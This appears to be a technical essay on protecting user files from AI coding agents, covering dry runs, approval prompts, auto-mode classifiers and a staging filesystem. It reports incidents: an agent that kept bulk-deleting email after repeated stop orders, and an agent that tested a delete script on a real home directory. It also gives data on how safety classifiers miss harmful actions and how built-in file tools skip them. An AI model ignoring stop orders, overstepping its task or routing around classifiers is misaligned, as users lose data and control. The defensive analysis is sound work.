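At the lowest level, "syntax", the tool checks only that the command is well formed and its settings load. `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` would pass because it is valid. At the "state" level, the tool also queries the real files or services without changing them, so it can list what is in the home directory and detect missing permissions. `terraform plan` works at this level. If a tool can't preview an effect, such as a call to an outside service with no test mode, Agent-First CLI recommends marking the effect as unsimulated so that the agent can allow for it.

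A preview that queries live state can still be wrong. According to Agent-First CLI, Terraform's plans sometimes omitted changes that its plug-ins calculated only when the user applied the plan. A dry run of `rsync` may list a transfer that later fails, because `rsync` checks some permissions only when it writes. In some versions, the dry run may also compare files differently from the real run.

Agent-First CLI traces such faults to tools that use separate code for the preview and the real run. The preview stops matching the real run when developers change one and forget the other. The paper recommends a single path through the code with a guard around the lines that write, the same structure as the edit function on Glama. Developers can test the tool by previewing an operation on a fixed set of files, running it for real and comparing the results.

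The standard `rm` has no dry-run option, so an agent has to preview deletions another way. A common method is to run `find logs -name '*.log' -print`, read the list and then replace `-print` with `-delete`, so that the same expression selects the files both times. However, if `-delete` comes before the name test, `find` deletes everything in the folder.

### When the files change after the preview

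Even an accurate preview shows the files only as they were when it ran. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to delete last year's logs. At 10:00 the agent previews `rm app-2025-*.log`. The list shows twelve monthly files, from `app-2025-01.log` to `app-2025-12.log`, and the owner approves it. At 10:04 a colleague saves her findings about an old failure in the same folder as `app-2025-outage.log`. At 10:06 the agent runs the command, which deletes her file along with the twelve logs.

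The shell replaces the wildcard with the names of all matching files just before it starts `rm`, and by then, thirteen files match. The preview was correct when the owner read it, but `rm` deletes the colleague's findings. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

The repair is to make the approval apply to a list of files instead of a pattern:

1. The preview expands the wildcard once and saves the result. For each file it records the full path and a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do.
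2. The owner approves the saved list.
3. The real run works through that list and doesn't use the wildcard to choose files.
4. Before it removes a file, it computes the hash again. If the hash is the same, the file goes to the trash. If it differs, or the file has gone, the program skips it and reports the difference.
5. At the end, the program expands the wildcard once more, only to report matching files that were not on the list.

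If a delayed job had also added a line to the December log at 10:05, the agent would receive this:

```
Moved to trash: 11 files
Skipped, changed since preview: app-2025-12.log
Not in preview, left alone: app-2025-outage.log
```

The agent can now preview the remaining two files separately or ask the owner about them.

The file can still change in the brief gap between computing the hash and removing the file. A program can narrow this gap by renaming the file into a holding folder on the same volume and checking the hash there. If the contents have changed, the program renames the file back, using the RENAME_NOREPLACE flag to avoid overwriting anything that has since taken the old name. Another program that already had the log open could still write to it, so logs in use are best left alone.

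Approving a folder raises the same problem, because `rm -r` removes whatever is inside when it runs. It is safer to remove the listed files one by one and then call `rmdir`, which fails if anything is left. An edit also needs a check that the target file hasn't changed since the preview. Foreguard's replay keeps the agent from altering a request after the preview, but its documentation describes no such check. A recorded `write_file` call contains the file's complete new contents, so replaying it an hour later erases anything added to the file in the meantime.

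### Scripts whose effects the command doesn't show

A preview based only on the command line can't list the files that `python3 cleanup.py` will delete. The script that followed Windows junctions into live files was supposed to clear out an old test environment. TechRadar reports that it removed around 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was meant to delete. A list of the files at their real locations would have been more than seven times as long as expected, while a description of the task would have mentioned only the test environment.

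Agents write many of these scripts, so a user can require every new script to have a dry-run option. The script sends each deletion through a single function, which prints the path in a dry run and removes the file in a real one. The printed paths come from the disk, so they can expose a false assumption even if the same model wrote the script. The model might still make a mistake in the dry-run code, such as leaving one deletion outside that function.

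This doesn't help with other people's programs, such as installers and build tools, whose code the agent can't easily change. For those, the agent can only run the program for real on staged files and see what changes.

### Steps that depend on a write that never happened

A simulated success can mislead an agent. Suppose the agent has to create a `2025` folder, move some invoices into it and check the result. Foreguard intercepts the first call and reports success. If the agent then lists the folder, Foreguard forwards that call because it is a read, and the real server returns an error because the folder doesn't exist. The agent may then try to create the folder again or choose another location. The real run would not have needed these extra steps, but they will also run if the user replays the log without reading it closely.

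ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a more honest response. Its dry-run mode returns the tool's name and arguments with the label `dryRun: true`, so the agent has been told that nothing happened and has less reason to report the work as finished. It still can't inspect the result of a step that never ran.

Previewing and approving one write at a time avoids the problem, because each preview starts from the real state of the files. But the user has to stay at the computer and never sees the whole plan in advance. To preview a long plan all at once, a program has to track the changes that earlier steps would have made.

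### Predictions by a language model

One proposal is to simulate the tools with a language model. In *Gecko* (2026), an agent tries its tool calls in a simulated environment before making them for real. Gecko checks that each call is valid, and a helper model then writes a response from the tool's description and a running record of the task. The agent can revise its plan after a failed attempt without paying for real services or causing side effects. Unlike the other designs, this one can simulate any tool whose inputs are known.

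For a file preview, however, the helper model would be guessing which files exist and what a command would do to them. Several groups have measured how well models make such predictions.

In *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) ran 357 shell commands in a virtual machine and compared the results with models' predictions. Attackers had typed the commands into decoy servers. A prediction counted as an exact match only if it was right about both the output and the changes to the system, allowing for differences in numbers and spacing. GPT-4.1-mini, a small general-purpose model, exactly matched the results of 24.7% of the commands. An even smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached 45.7%, or 48.2% after they removed training examples with many redundant arguments. Both models are weak by current standards, and attackers' commands are not typical of those an agent would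 use to tidy up files.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tested much larger models on recorded sessions of AI agents. For terminal commands, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 59.18 out of 100. This score is a judge model's average quality rating, not the percentage of predictions that were right. Separate tests with fixed rules are easier to interpret. In these, the best model reproduced an expected error in 88.7% of terminal cases, but it was right in only 56.1% when a response depended on an earlier change, such as reading a file that the agent had written. A dry run of several steps requires the model to keep track of such changes.

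The judge's instructions also made the test easier than producing a real preview. Because the simulator had no access to the disk, the instructions allowed any plausible listing of a folder that existed before the session. A preview of a deletion is useless if the file names are plausible but wrong.

In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's terminal score on the same benchmark from 55.76 with a plain prompt to 65.42 by adding notes from recorded sessions and an explicit record of the current state. They also had a prompted model simulate ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent succeeded 97% of the time in the simulation, but the same actions succeeded 3% of the time when the researchers replayed them in the real game. In one case the agent used a `put` command that the game doesn't support. The simulating model responded as if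 the command had worked, and its later answers were consistent with that mistake.

With the notes and the record of state, the agent succeeded in 88% of the simulated games, and 85% of the plans also worked in the real game. A good simulator can therefore avoid most of this failure in a small, regular world. But a person's disk holds far more than a text game, and much of it is unlike anything in earlier sessions.

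*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that simulations were more convincing when the simulator had access to real data. A judge model saw two endings to a session, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, past tool calls and read-only versions of network services. But a convincing response can still be wrong, and someone previewing a new action has no original conversation to consult.

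Newer models will probably predict better, but they will still need to check what is on the disk. For ordinary deletions, edits and moves, the harness can list the files or compute the diff directly, which gives the actual file names in a fraction of a second. A language model is more useful for explaining that list to the user than for producing it.

### The test that deleted a home directory

The loss of Sebastien Guillemot's home directory in August 2026 began with an attempt to make deletion safer. Guillemot (2026) explains in *Bad news* that agents had been filling the disk with files in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary data. Guillemot asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and delete that part afterwards. Fable then started reviewing its design without being asked. During the review, a safety classifier moved the session to Opus 5 and later to the older Opus 4.8.

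Opus 4.8 noticed that deleting through a link inside `/tmp` could remove files elsewhere. It wrote a delete script meant to work only inside `/tmp`, then tested the script on the real home directory to prove that it would delete nothing there.

The accounts differ on what happened next. Tom's Hardware blames the reused variable in the test's cleanup step, after the check itself had correctly flagged the home directory. Guillemot's thread reports only that the test tried to delete the home directory and that the protection failed, with no mention of a separate cleanup step. This simplified script, which is an illustration and not Claude's own code, has the fault that Tom's Hardware describes:

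```
target="$HOME"
check_is_safe "$target"    # correctly answers "no"
rm -rf "$target"           # should remove the test's temporary folder
```

On either account, this was a live test, not a dry run. The process had permission to delete the home directory and contained a command that could do it, so the user's files were safe only if every line was right. A dry-run option would have helped only if it had also covered the cleanup line. Tom's Hardware plausibly suggests that the switch to a weaker model contributed, since Fable might have caught the mistake. But a test of a deletion safeguard shouldn't put real files at risk if the model makes an error.

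To test whether a safeguard rejects the home directory, a script only needs to call the checking function and check the result, without any delete command. If the test has to delete something, it can create a temporary folder with a few worthless files and set the `HOME` variable to that folder before the script starts. Running the test under an account with no write access to the user's files also protects against mistakes in the test, because a misplaced `rm -rf` would fail with an error.

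## The case for asking before acting

A dry run can list the files that a command would delete, but the list doesn't show whether the user wants to keep them. Two people might each have a folder called `old-invoices`, one full of duplicates and the other holding the only records for a tax audit. The same command would delete either folder. Only someone who knows what the user wants can tell which folder is safe to delete, so the agent should ask that person before deleting it.

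Asking also works when nothing can be restored. The trash doesn't help if the agent is emptying the trash, freeing space on a full disk or deleting data on another company's server. A dry run helps in those cases only if somebody reads it and can stop the real run, which is a form of confirmation.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can judge for themselves when to ask. It used 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or clearing a build cache, with each instruction written in 32 versions. The clearest versions name the exact target, while the vaguest use phrases like "the old one" that fit several candidates. The researchers also varied the stakes by placing the same operation on either a contained development system or a shared one where a mistake would be permanent. They turned off approval prompts, so each agent had to decide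 whether to ask.

The agents acted about as often in high-stakes runs (64.0%) as in low-stakes ones (65.5%). They asked more questions when the target was unclear, but not when the potential damage was greater. The share of runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. When the agents acted on an instruction with a unique target, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest targets. None of these models is among the strongest available now, and better ones may be more careful. Still, a harness that requests confirmation based on what an operation does won't depend on the agent recognizing the danger.

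### How a harness asks

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several permission modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic's example prompt for a shell command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test` and four answers: yes, yes and don't ask again for `npm test *`, yes and switch to auto mode, or no. The user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no. If the user refuses with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working, so a user can tell the agent something it didn't know, such as "No, those are the only copies."

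If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule in the project's settings, and future sessions in that project skip the question. For file edits, the approval ends with the session. Users can also write their own rules to allow, ask about or deny an operation. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so an ask rule produces a prompt even if a narrower allow rule matches the same command. Some deletions need more specific approval. For example, a rule that allows `find *`, where `*` stands for any text, doesn't cover a `find` command with `-delete`.

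The table shows what happens in each mode when the user has written no rules and an agent tries to delete either a folder inside the project or the user's whole home directory.

| Mode | `rm -rf drafts` | `rm -rf ~` |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Accept edits | Runs | Asks the user |
| Auto | Classifier decides | Classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Refuses | Refuses |
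| Bypass permissions | Runs | Asks the user |

Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for containers and virtual machines, where the agent can't damage the main system. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. By default, it blocks actions that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, Claude Code checks for uncommitted work and passes the result to the classifier. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so many users now see few prompts unless they change the setting.

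OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the operating system confines Codex, typically to the current project. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond that boundary. Deleting a file inside the project doesn't in itself cross the boundary. Under the `never` policy, Codex doesn't stop for approval.

Users can also have a second agent decide on approval requests, a feature called Auto-review. OpenAI argues for a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as an obstacle. OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

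During an unattended run, nobody is there to answer a confirmation prompt. In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses every call that would have produced one. In auto mode, a non-interactive run can't fall back to prompting after repeated blocks, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work. Refusing is the right default for deletions, though the user may come back to an unfinished job.

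Developers who build their own agents on Claude can add a confirmation step in a function called `canUseTool`. Anthropic warns that a call already approved by a mode or an allow rule never reaches this function. If a developer puts a deletion check there and also allows all shell commands, the check never runs on those commands.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, the AI researcher Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The request, which Willison (2026) quotes, ended with "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the harness condensed the session and lost the instruction. The agent began to delete mail in bulk. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and Yue had to run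 to the Mac mini to stop it.

One of the agent's commands included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", so at least some of the mail may have gone to a trash folder, where Yue could have recovered it.

Yue had asked for confirmation only in the conversation, so nothing enforced the request once it dropped out of the session. With an enforced confirmation prompt, the harness checks each tool call against its rules before running it, even if the request is no longer in the model's context. Such a prompt would also have made the agent wait at the first deletion, giving Yue time to respond.

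Auto mode partly shares this weakness. Its classifier treats a statement such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions, but it finds that statement by rereading the conversation at each check, so the boundary can be lost when Claude Code condenses the session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. A user who would rather be asked can write an ask rule, which still prompts the user in auto and bypass modes.

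### How often people catch a dangerous command

An enforced prompt protects files only if the person reads it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reader would also approve 97 commands out of 100 if 97 were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. However, people also reject safe plans that aren't what they had in mind.

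Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier.

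The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

Testers also became less careful, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the habit that Raskin described. The classifier's rate didn't change. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, part of the decline could reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

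The setting was artificial in ways that could push the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they had less reason to read closely. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should make them easier for a classifier to recognise, whereas real losses often come from a plausible command based on one wrong assumption. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

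Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the test in the announcement that made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, which also promotes auto mode as a way to ship about 25% more code changes. Willison, discussing the post's separate results on prompt injection, wanted more independent confirmation. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, because people would have to be more than six times as watchful with their own files as the testers were with someone else's to match the classifier.

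The same announcement compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. But users chose their own modes, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

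Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any `python` command, for example, also allows a Python script that deletes a folder. A fair comparison should therefore count sessions where people no longer see prompts, as well as those where they click through them.

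### Why the classifier's miss rate varies

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a less favourable miss rate, based on real mistakes. The company collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and either the employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

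In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

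An independent test soon afterwards produced a much higher rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%).

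Much of the gap comes from the choice of cases. In Anthropic's sample, a person had already recognised that something was wrong. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that the right and wrong commands might differ by a few characters in a job's name. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not their output. Anthropic designed it this way so that hostile text in a file can't influence it, but this also means it can't check who owns a job in the list the agent has just retrieved.

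The agent made 93 of the 253 changes with the built-in file tools, which auto mode allows inside the project without consulting the classifier, and 51 of those changes were unsafe. Often the agent couldn't find the command it expected, so it used these tools to edit the file where the simulated service kept its records. Counting only the actions the classifier reviewed, the miss rate falls to 70.3%. One of the four kinds of task, removing old stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Across the other three kinds, auto mode allowed 37 of 58 unsafe actions, or 64%.

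Ji and colleagues warn that their rate is not directly comparable with the 17%. Neither figure estimates how often auto mode fails in everyday use. But the stress test shows that the classifier is much weaker when a command looks routine and only the target is wrong, which is a common way to lose files.

Commands with hidden effects cause similar trouble. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a project's own tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode. They ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier, so the result tests the method more than Anthropic's own model.

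| Test | Dangerous cases | Not stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 prompts with a clearly dangerous command | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.4% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool | 63% of tasks ended in harm | 3.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | 81% | 19.8% |

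### A prompt and a trash default together

Some arithmetic shows how confirmation combines with a trash default. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous deletions, all of files that the trash could hold. The calculation rests on three further assumptions:

- Reviewers block the same share of these deletions as they did in the tests above, although few of the actions in those tests were ordinary file deletions.
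- When a deletion goes ahead, there is an 80% chance that the file lands in the trash and the user restores it in time. This is a guess. The other 20% stands for scripts that bypass the trash and losses that nobody notices until the trash has erased the file.
- The two safeguards fail independently, so the trash works equally well on the deletions that a reviewer misses.

| Reviewer | Deletions blocked | Lost without a trash | Lost with a trash |
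|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Person, average of the test | 14 | 86 | 17 |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5 | 95 | 19 |
| Classifier, clearly dangerous commands | 89 | 11 | 2 |
| Classifier, ambiguous requests | 19 | 81 | 16 |

With an inattentive person at the keyboard, the trash provides nearly all the protection. On its own it cuts the losses from 100 to 20, and the person's answers prevent only three more. A classifier that detects clearly dangerous commands cuts those 20 losses to two. For a deletion that can't go to the trash, only the "without a trash" column applies, and there even a poor reviewer saves 14 files.

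The most doubtful assumption is that the two safeguards fail independently. A second safeguard is most useful when it relies on different information from the first, but deletions inside a Python script may evade both a classifier that reads the command line and a replacement for `rm`. If all 11 deletions that the classifier misses come from such scripts, the trash restores none of them and the user loses 11 files instead of two.

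### What a useful prompt would show

People might do better with more informative prompts, since Zhong and colleagues identified uninformative approval requests as one cause of trouble. The prompt in Anthropic's example shows a command and a description, but the agent writes the description itself as part of its tool call. If the agent wrongly believes a folder is empty, its description will probably repeat the mistake.

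For a deletion, the user needs to know which paths it affects, how many files they contain and whether anyone could restore them. The harness can collect all three from the disk without relying on the agent. For the command that deleted a user's home directory in December 2025, a prompt could look like this, with invented numbers:

```
Delete 4 folders?
  tests/       38 files        saved in Git
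  patches/     12 files        saved in Git
  plan/        6 files         NOT saved in Git
  /Users/ana/  214,250 files   OUTSIDE THE PROJECT
These files will not go to the trash. No backup found.
```

The question should also come just before the operation, and the answer, like approval of a preview, should cover only the files listed. The question Davidov remembers answering didn't mention the photos.

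The best evidence that such information helps comes from Wu and colleagues, whose system, Caper, shows a reviewer what a command did. Caper saves the state of a container that has no network access, runs the command there and holds back the output. It then sends the reviewer a short report of the files changed, protected files read and connections attempted. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

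In one task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`, which also replaces a source file's contents with a comment. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's report included the lines that had changed, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then copied the project's files into place itself and finished the task without damage.

The reviewer in these tests was a language model. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so a reviewer who saw only those had no way to tell them apart. Wu and colleagues gave the same model different amounts of information:

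| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects, no conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

Without the report, the reviewer prevented harm mainly by being suspicious of every command, so it also blocked most of the harmless ones. Reporting predicted effects reduced the harm, but the reviewer blocked just as many harmless commands. When the report gave observed effects instead, it blocked almost none of them. For a person, that would mean far fewer of the false alarms that Platt blamed for inattention.

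The conversation seems to be a distraction in the last row, probably because of how the test was designed. The user never asked for the hidden damage, so a reviewer could reject it without knowing the request. In ordinary use, the user may want `src/` deleted, and the reviewer needs the conversation to know that. The differences also rest on few cases, since 7.8% is eight tasks and 1.0% is one.

A weaker reviewer model benefited less. With the report, it blocked only 4.9% of the harmless twins, down from 53.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report made the model more permissive but no better at spotting damage. A tidy list of files might falsely reassure a tired person in the same way.

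None of these experiments tested a better prompt on people. Anthropic's method could be used for this with little change. Half the testers would see only the dangerous command, and the other half would also see which files it would delete and whether those files could be recovered.

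## The case for holding changes in the filesystem until review

Like Caper, YoloFS runs a command before anyone has approved it, but on the user's own Linux computer instead of in a container. It keeps the agent's changes in a holding area, a technique called staging. The agent sees the changed files, but the real files don't change until the user commits the session.

Zhong and colleagues argue for this design because a command filter checks only the text of a command, which doesn't reliably show its effect. To prevent deletion, the filter would have to recognize `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many alternatives. The same command can also do different things in different projects. `cargo build` compiles a Rust program and can run build scripts from the packages the program depends on. If an attacker has tampered with one of those packages, this ordinary command may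 read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and change the user's shell settings.

Each of these programs must call the filesystem to open, write or remove a particular file, so a safeguard there doesn't rely on guesses about what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues make this point on the project's website, where they contrast the filesystem's access to a command's effect with a filter's access to its text.

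If the filesystem holds changes until review, nobody has to judge in advance whether `cargo build` is safe, because the agent and the user can inspect its changes afterwards and undo them. But nobody can undo reading a secret, so YoloFS can pause that kind of access and ask first.

Staging also solves a problem with dry runs that simulate success, in which an agent is told it has created a folder but then can't find it. With staging, the agent can find the folder, so later steps of a plan can build on earlier ones.

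### How YoloFS stages a change

YoloFS is a stackable filesystem, meaning it sits on top of the disk's existing filesystem and passes requests down to it. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, it covers the entire disk, including files outside the project. A command-line program starts each of the agent's commands in an environment where every path leads through YoloFS, so a script that writes to a folder outside the project changes only a staged copy.

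Three structures keep track of the changes:

- The file store is a folder that holds the contents of each file the agent has created or changed, under a number instead of a name.
- The override tree is a map from paths to contents. For each path the agent has affected, it points to a numbered file in the store, to something on the real disk, or to nothing.
- The journal lists every change to that map in order.

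When the agent opens a file to read it, YoloFS looks up the path in the override tree and uses the real file if it finds no entry. When the agent opens a real file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into the store and sends all writes to the copy. If the agent truncates a file to zero length, YoloFS creates an empty file in the store instead of copying the original.

Suppose a project contains `notes.txt` and a 40 GB folder called `video`, which includes a small file, `captions.txt`. An agent does three things:

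1. It runs `rm notes.txt`. YoloFS maps that path to nothing, so the file disappears from the agent's view.
2. It runs `mv video media`. YoloFS points `media` to the real `video` folder and maps the old name to nothing. It copies no data, so this is as quick for 40 GB as for an empty folder.
3. It corrects a typo in `media/captions.txt`. YoloFS copies the file into the store as number 1 and writes the correction there.

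The override tree now looks like this:

| Path the agent uses | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | Nothing |
| `video` | Nothing |
| `media` | The real folder `video` |
| `media/captions.txt` | File 1 in the store |

In simplified form, the journal contains one deletion (D), one rename (R) and one staged file (S):

```
D  notes.txt
R  video -> media
S  media/captions.txt = file 1
```

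Both `notes.txt` and `video` are still on the real disk, and so is the typo. When the user asks for a review, the command-line program replays the journal, compares the result with the real disk and lists the net changes. The user can commit them, abort the session or leave everything staged for later.

To commit, YoloFS deletes the real `notes.txt`, renames the real folder and replaces the old captions with file 1. To abort, it clears the override tree, the store and the journal, and nothing on the real disk needs repair. The agent can't commit or abort, because YoloFS rejects such requests from any process in the agent's environment. If the computer crashes before the user decides, YoloFS rebuilds the staged view from the journal.

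After a commit, the real `notes.txt` is gone. A user who commits too quickly still needs a trash folder or a backup, so staging works best alongside them.

### A snapshot after every command

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. If the agent later writes to a file that was in the store before the marker, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old version. The agent also receives a summary of the files the command created, changed or deleted.

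If the summary shows a mistake, the agent can "travel" back to an earlier snapshot. The program replays the relevant part of the journal and gives YoloFS the override tree from that moment. In the example, travelling to the snapshot after the first command would restore the name `video` and the typo, but `notes.txt` would still be missing. To recover that file, the agent would have to travel to a snapshot from before the deletion and then repeat the rename and the correction.

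YoloFS keeps the part of the journal that the agent has abandoned, so the agent can return to it if rolling back was a mistake, and the user can see what the agent tried. A rollback in ZFS, a filesystem with built-in snapshots, discards everything after the chosen snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong.

### Rules that pause an access

Users can set one of five rules for any file or folder. A rule on a folder covers everything inside it unless a file or subfolder has its own.

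| Rule | Reading or running a file | Changing a file |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | Yes, in staging |
| Write-ask | Yes | Asks the user |
| Read-only | Yes | No |
| Ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Deny | No | No |

When an access requires an answer from the user, YoloFS suspends the requesting program and shows the user the path, operation and program name. It refuses the access if nobody answers in time. The user can also save the answer as a rule. In the example of the compromised Rust package, the user would have to decide whether a build script may read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, which is much easier to judge than whether `cargo build` is safe. After a refusal, the agent sees the blocked request in its summary and can undo the build and choose another package.

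These rules apply to a path whichever program uses it. An agent therefore can't use `cat` in the shell to read a file that the built-in read tool is blocked from reading, but a rule can also be too broad. For example, a user who permanently allows access to an SSH key so that Git can upload code also allows every build script to read it.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would notice damage that a command's name didn't reveal. They prepared 11 small projects and asked the agent to do a routine job in each, such as running a linter (a program that checks code for errors), formatting files or migrating data. Every job had a destructive side effect. For example, the linter deleted source files, and the cleanup script also removed the README and backup files.

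Three of the projects kept the harmful code in one readable script. In three others, a Makefile called a second script, and in two more, at least three such steps led to the code. The last three used compiled programs without source code. A test program ran each agent in a simulated terminal, answered its permission prompts according to a fixed policy and checked the files afterwards.

| Harness and model | Result in 11 tasks |
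|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS, Sonnet 4.6 | The agent repaired 8, and the damage in 3 stayed staged |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 ended in damage, and the agent asked first in 1 |
| Copilot, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 ended in damage, and the agent asked first in 1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | The harness asked first in all 11 |
| Gemini, Gemini 3 Flash | 9 ended in damage, and the command failed to run in 2 |

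Codex asked for permission to run each command outside its sandbox because the command had failed inside it. The prompt showed only the command, so a user would have had no particular reason to refuse. The researchers therefore counted these cases as neither successes nor failures.

With YoloFS, Claude saw that the linter had deleted two files, judged this unusual for a linter and restored the earlier state. When a packaging command deleted the source folder, the README and the licence, Claude restored the earlier state first, then traced the cause through three levels of scripts. The researchers had not given it any extra instruction to look for damage.

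Claude accepted the damage in the other three tasks because it looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude treated as normal for a deployment. An installer overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with default settings, and a tool for fixing configuration files reset them. Claude checked the new contents in both cases and found them reasonable. The original files were still on the real disk, but a user who trusted Claude's judgment would have committed the changes and lost the originals.

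The fairest comparison is with plain Claude Code, because it used the same model. That comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the summary from the effect of being able to undo. An agent that received only the summary might have noticed the same eight problems, but the files would already have been gone.

The experiment also doesn't show how often Claude would undo a legitimate command that happens to delete files, because none of the 11 YoloFS tasks had a harmless counterpart. Wu and colleagues included a closely matched harmless version of each dangerous task to test for this kind of error.

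Zhong and colleagues kept the projects to between 10 and 41 lines of code so that unexpected effects would be easier to detect. The small size also helped the agents without YoloFS. Two missing files stand out in the summary of such a small project, but a real build may create thousands of files, and a deletion could be hard to find among them. The best current models are well ahead of Sonnet 4.6. They would probably detect more of the damage with YoloFS, and might also inspect more of the scripts before running them.

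### Prompts in 112 routine tasks

A second experiment measured how often each harness interrupts the user during ordinary work. The researchers combined 18 operations, such as reading, overwriting, deleting and moving, with paths inside the project, paths outside it, and paths through a symbolic link, which is a file or folder that points to another location. Each task consisted of one operation, which the test program always allowed, choosing "don't ask again" where possible.

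| | With YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
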